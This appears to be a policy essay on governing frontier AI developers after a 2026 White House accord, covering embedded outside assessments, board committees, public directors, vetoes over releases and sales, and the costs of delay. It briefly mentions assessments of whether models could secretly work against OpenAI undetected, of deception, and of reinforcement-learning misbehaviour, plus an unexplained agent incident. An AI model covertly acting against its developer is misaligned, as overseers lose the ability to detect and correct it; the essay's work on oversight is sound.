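On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised to accept outside scrutiny, but the accord does not change who elects their directors. The one-page document is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

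Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

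The committee may be the most useful of the four layers because directors, unlike an auditor, can give executives orders. But whoever already elects the board still chooses those directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who they are.

OpenAI described its first outside assessments after the accord in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. They are "embedded" because the assessors work inside the company. The terms differ considerably:

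| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI without detection | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | The first assessment covers only that run |
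| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

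Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant more access.

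Transluce's visit will last only six weeks. The trouble with OpenAI's agents lasted about nine weeks, from their first messages in May to the attack in July, so a six-week visit could easily have missed the worst of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

Even a continuous assessment might change nothing if its findings carry little weight in decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of embedded evaluations. Transluce's link to the OpenAI Foundation's board is therefore important. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can raise disputes with the committee directly. The committee has little visible staff of its own and needs Transluce's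 findings, while Transluce needs the committee's authority because it cannot stop anything itself. But if Transluce finds a serious danger in an internal model and the committee does nothing, the public may never learn of it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to test whether such arrangements amount to control. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person in the company has the power to stop a decision, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
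2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new models too quickly for people to test them?

A good answer, in their view, names a person, gives a date and a number, and describes a power to stop that has been used or tested. The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Kolter's testimony that his committee twice formally requested a delay partly meets this standard, but it doesn't include how many decisions the company changed.

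Their third question raises a problem for both public directors and assessors. Suppose a developer produces a new model every two months and a proper check takes three. If the same team does all the checks, it can finish four a year while the company produces six models. The company must then hire more checkers, slow down or release two models a year without a proper check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model takes to build and to check, so that others can see the gap.

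Ball suggests another alternative to a seat, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by government would certify developers that volunteered and met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, so a certifier could penalise a developer by withdrawing its certificate. However, people harmed by such misuse would lose a way to claim compensation, and a reckless developer might decline to take part. The protection would also not cover a case like Hugging Face, where the developer's own testing caused the harm.

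### A disputed release and a sale of the company

Two hypothetical decisions help show how kinds of seat differ. In the first, executives want to release a model now, but an outside evaluator recommends three more months of testing. Waiting would cost the company $20 million and prevent $50 million of damage to outsiders. In the second, a buyer offers $600 billion for a developer worth $500 billion and plans to close its safety team.

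| Design | Disputed release | Sale of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who elect four of seven directors | Their four directors can delay it if they all agree | The same four can refuse it |
| Workers who elect three of nine | They need two more votes | Staff who own shares may favour it |
| Four staff directors, four investors' directors and one neutral member | The neutral member decides if the two sides disagree | The neutral member loses if both sides want the money |
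| A government with a golden share over sales | It has no veto | It can refuse, depending on its politics |
| One public director with the reserved matters above | She can delay it for 90 days | She can refuse it |

The trustees' four directors hold a majority on the seven-member board, but they need all four votes to approve the delay if the other three directors oppose it. If each of the four independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting it, all four will do so only 41 percent of the time. An extra trustee-elected director would give them some room for disagreement. On the sale, a public benefit corporation's directors are free to reject the higher price. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger, so a buyer who persuaded most ordinary shareholders would still need support from the trustees' directors.

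Worker directors would probably be more useful in the dispute over the release, because their colleagues ran the tests. The sale would put them under much more pressure. If 5,000 employees owned a tenth of the company, its sale would earn them an extra $10 billion, or $2 million each on average. They might still oppose a buyer who planned to dismiss them, but they would be defending their jobs, and any benefit to the public would be incidental.

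The golden share in the table resembles the one the American government holds in US Steel. A government might use it to block a foreign buyer but approve an equally reckless domestic one. If the government also owned half of the company's ordinary shares, as under the Sanders bill, it would gain $50 billion from the sale. The government's directors could delay the release if they controlled the board, but the extra profit would give them a reason not to.

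The public director has the clearest powers in both cases, but she could use them badly. The larger company might have better security than a developer running out of money. If she vetoed the sale and the developer went bankrupt, a court could approve a sale of its models without the shareholders' consent, and her veto might not bind the court. She should therefore have to give her reasons in writing and consider what would happen to the models if the sale failed.

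### Delay, leaks, loyalty and rivals

Delays can be expensive. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a 90-day delay would postpone about $1.2 billion of revenue, and the company might never recover some of it. If it lost all of it, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 1.2 percentage points to be worth the cost. The director should therefore use her veto rarely. A charter could allow her 120 days of delay each year, so that delaying a doubtful release in March would leave her fewer days for a dangerous one in October. It could allow more if an outside evaluator agreed that the danger was serious.

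How people judge a public director would affect how often she used her power to delay. If they blame her for every accident but never for a cure lost by waiting, she will delay too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, and that standard would also suit a public director.

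Leaks are a more manageable problem. A public director and ten staff would add little to the number of people who already know a developer's secrets, since many employees do. She could read the most sensitive papers on site, on company equipment, and accept the same penalties as an employee for disclosing them without permission. The company would still have to define in advance what she may publish, because otherwise it could call any embarrassing dissent a leak.

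Divided loyalty is harder to avoid, because even at a public benefit corporation the public director would have to balance the public's interests against investors' returns. The company could address this by giving her a seat and a vote on the board, with access to its papers, while an independent body held the vetoes through a special share. Shareholders who do not control a company can generally vote their shares as they like, so the body could put the public first without breaching a director's duty. The company would have to let her share confidential papers with the body so that the body had the evidence it needed to decide.

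Then there are rivals that accept no such limits. Suppose a careful developer delays a model that would do $50 million of damage. Some of its customers switch to a rival's model, which would do $80 million of damage if all of them used it. If a fraction q of them switch, the delay reduces the total damage only when

50 > 80q,

which means that fewer than 63 percent may switch. When nearly everyone would switch, a veto over one company's releases could make the public worse off.

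A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with its rivals to accept similar checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. AI developers could use a shared outside evaluator, so that none would have to open its code to a competitor. They would also need competition authorities to accept the arrangement, since an agreement to delay products can keep prices high.

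The vetoes over a sale or a change of purpose do not depend on such an agreement, because they would not slow the company's research. They could still make it harder to raise money, since investors would give up the chance of selling to the highest bidder. A developer with many eager investors could accept that more easily than one close to running out of cash, so the best time to adopt these vetoes is while money is easy to raise.
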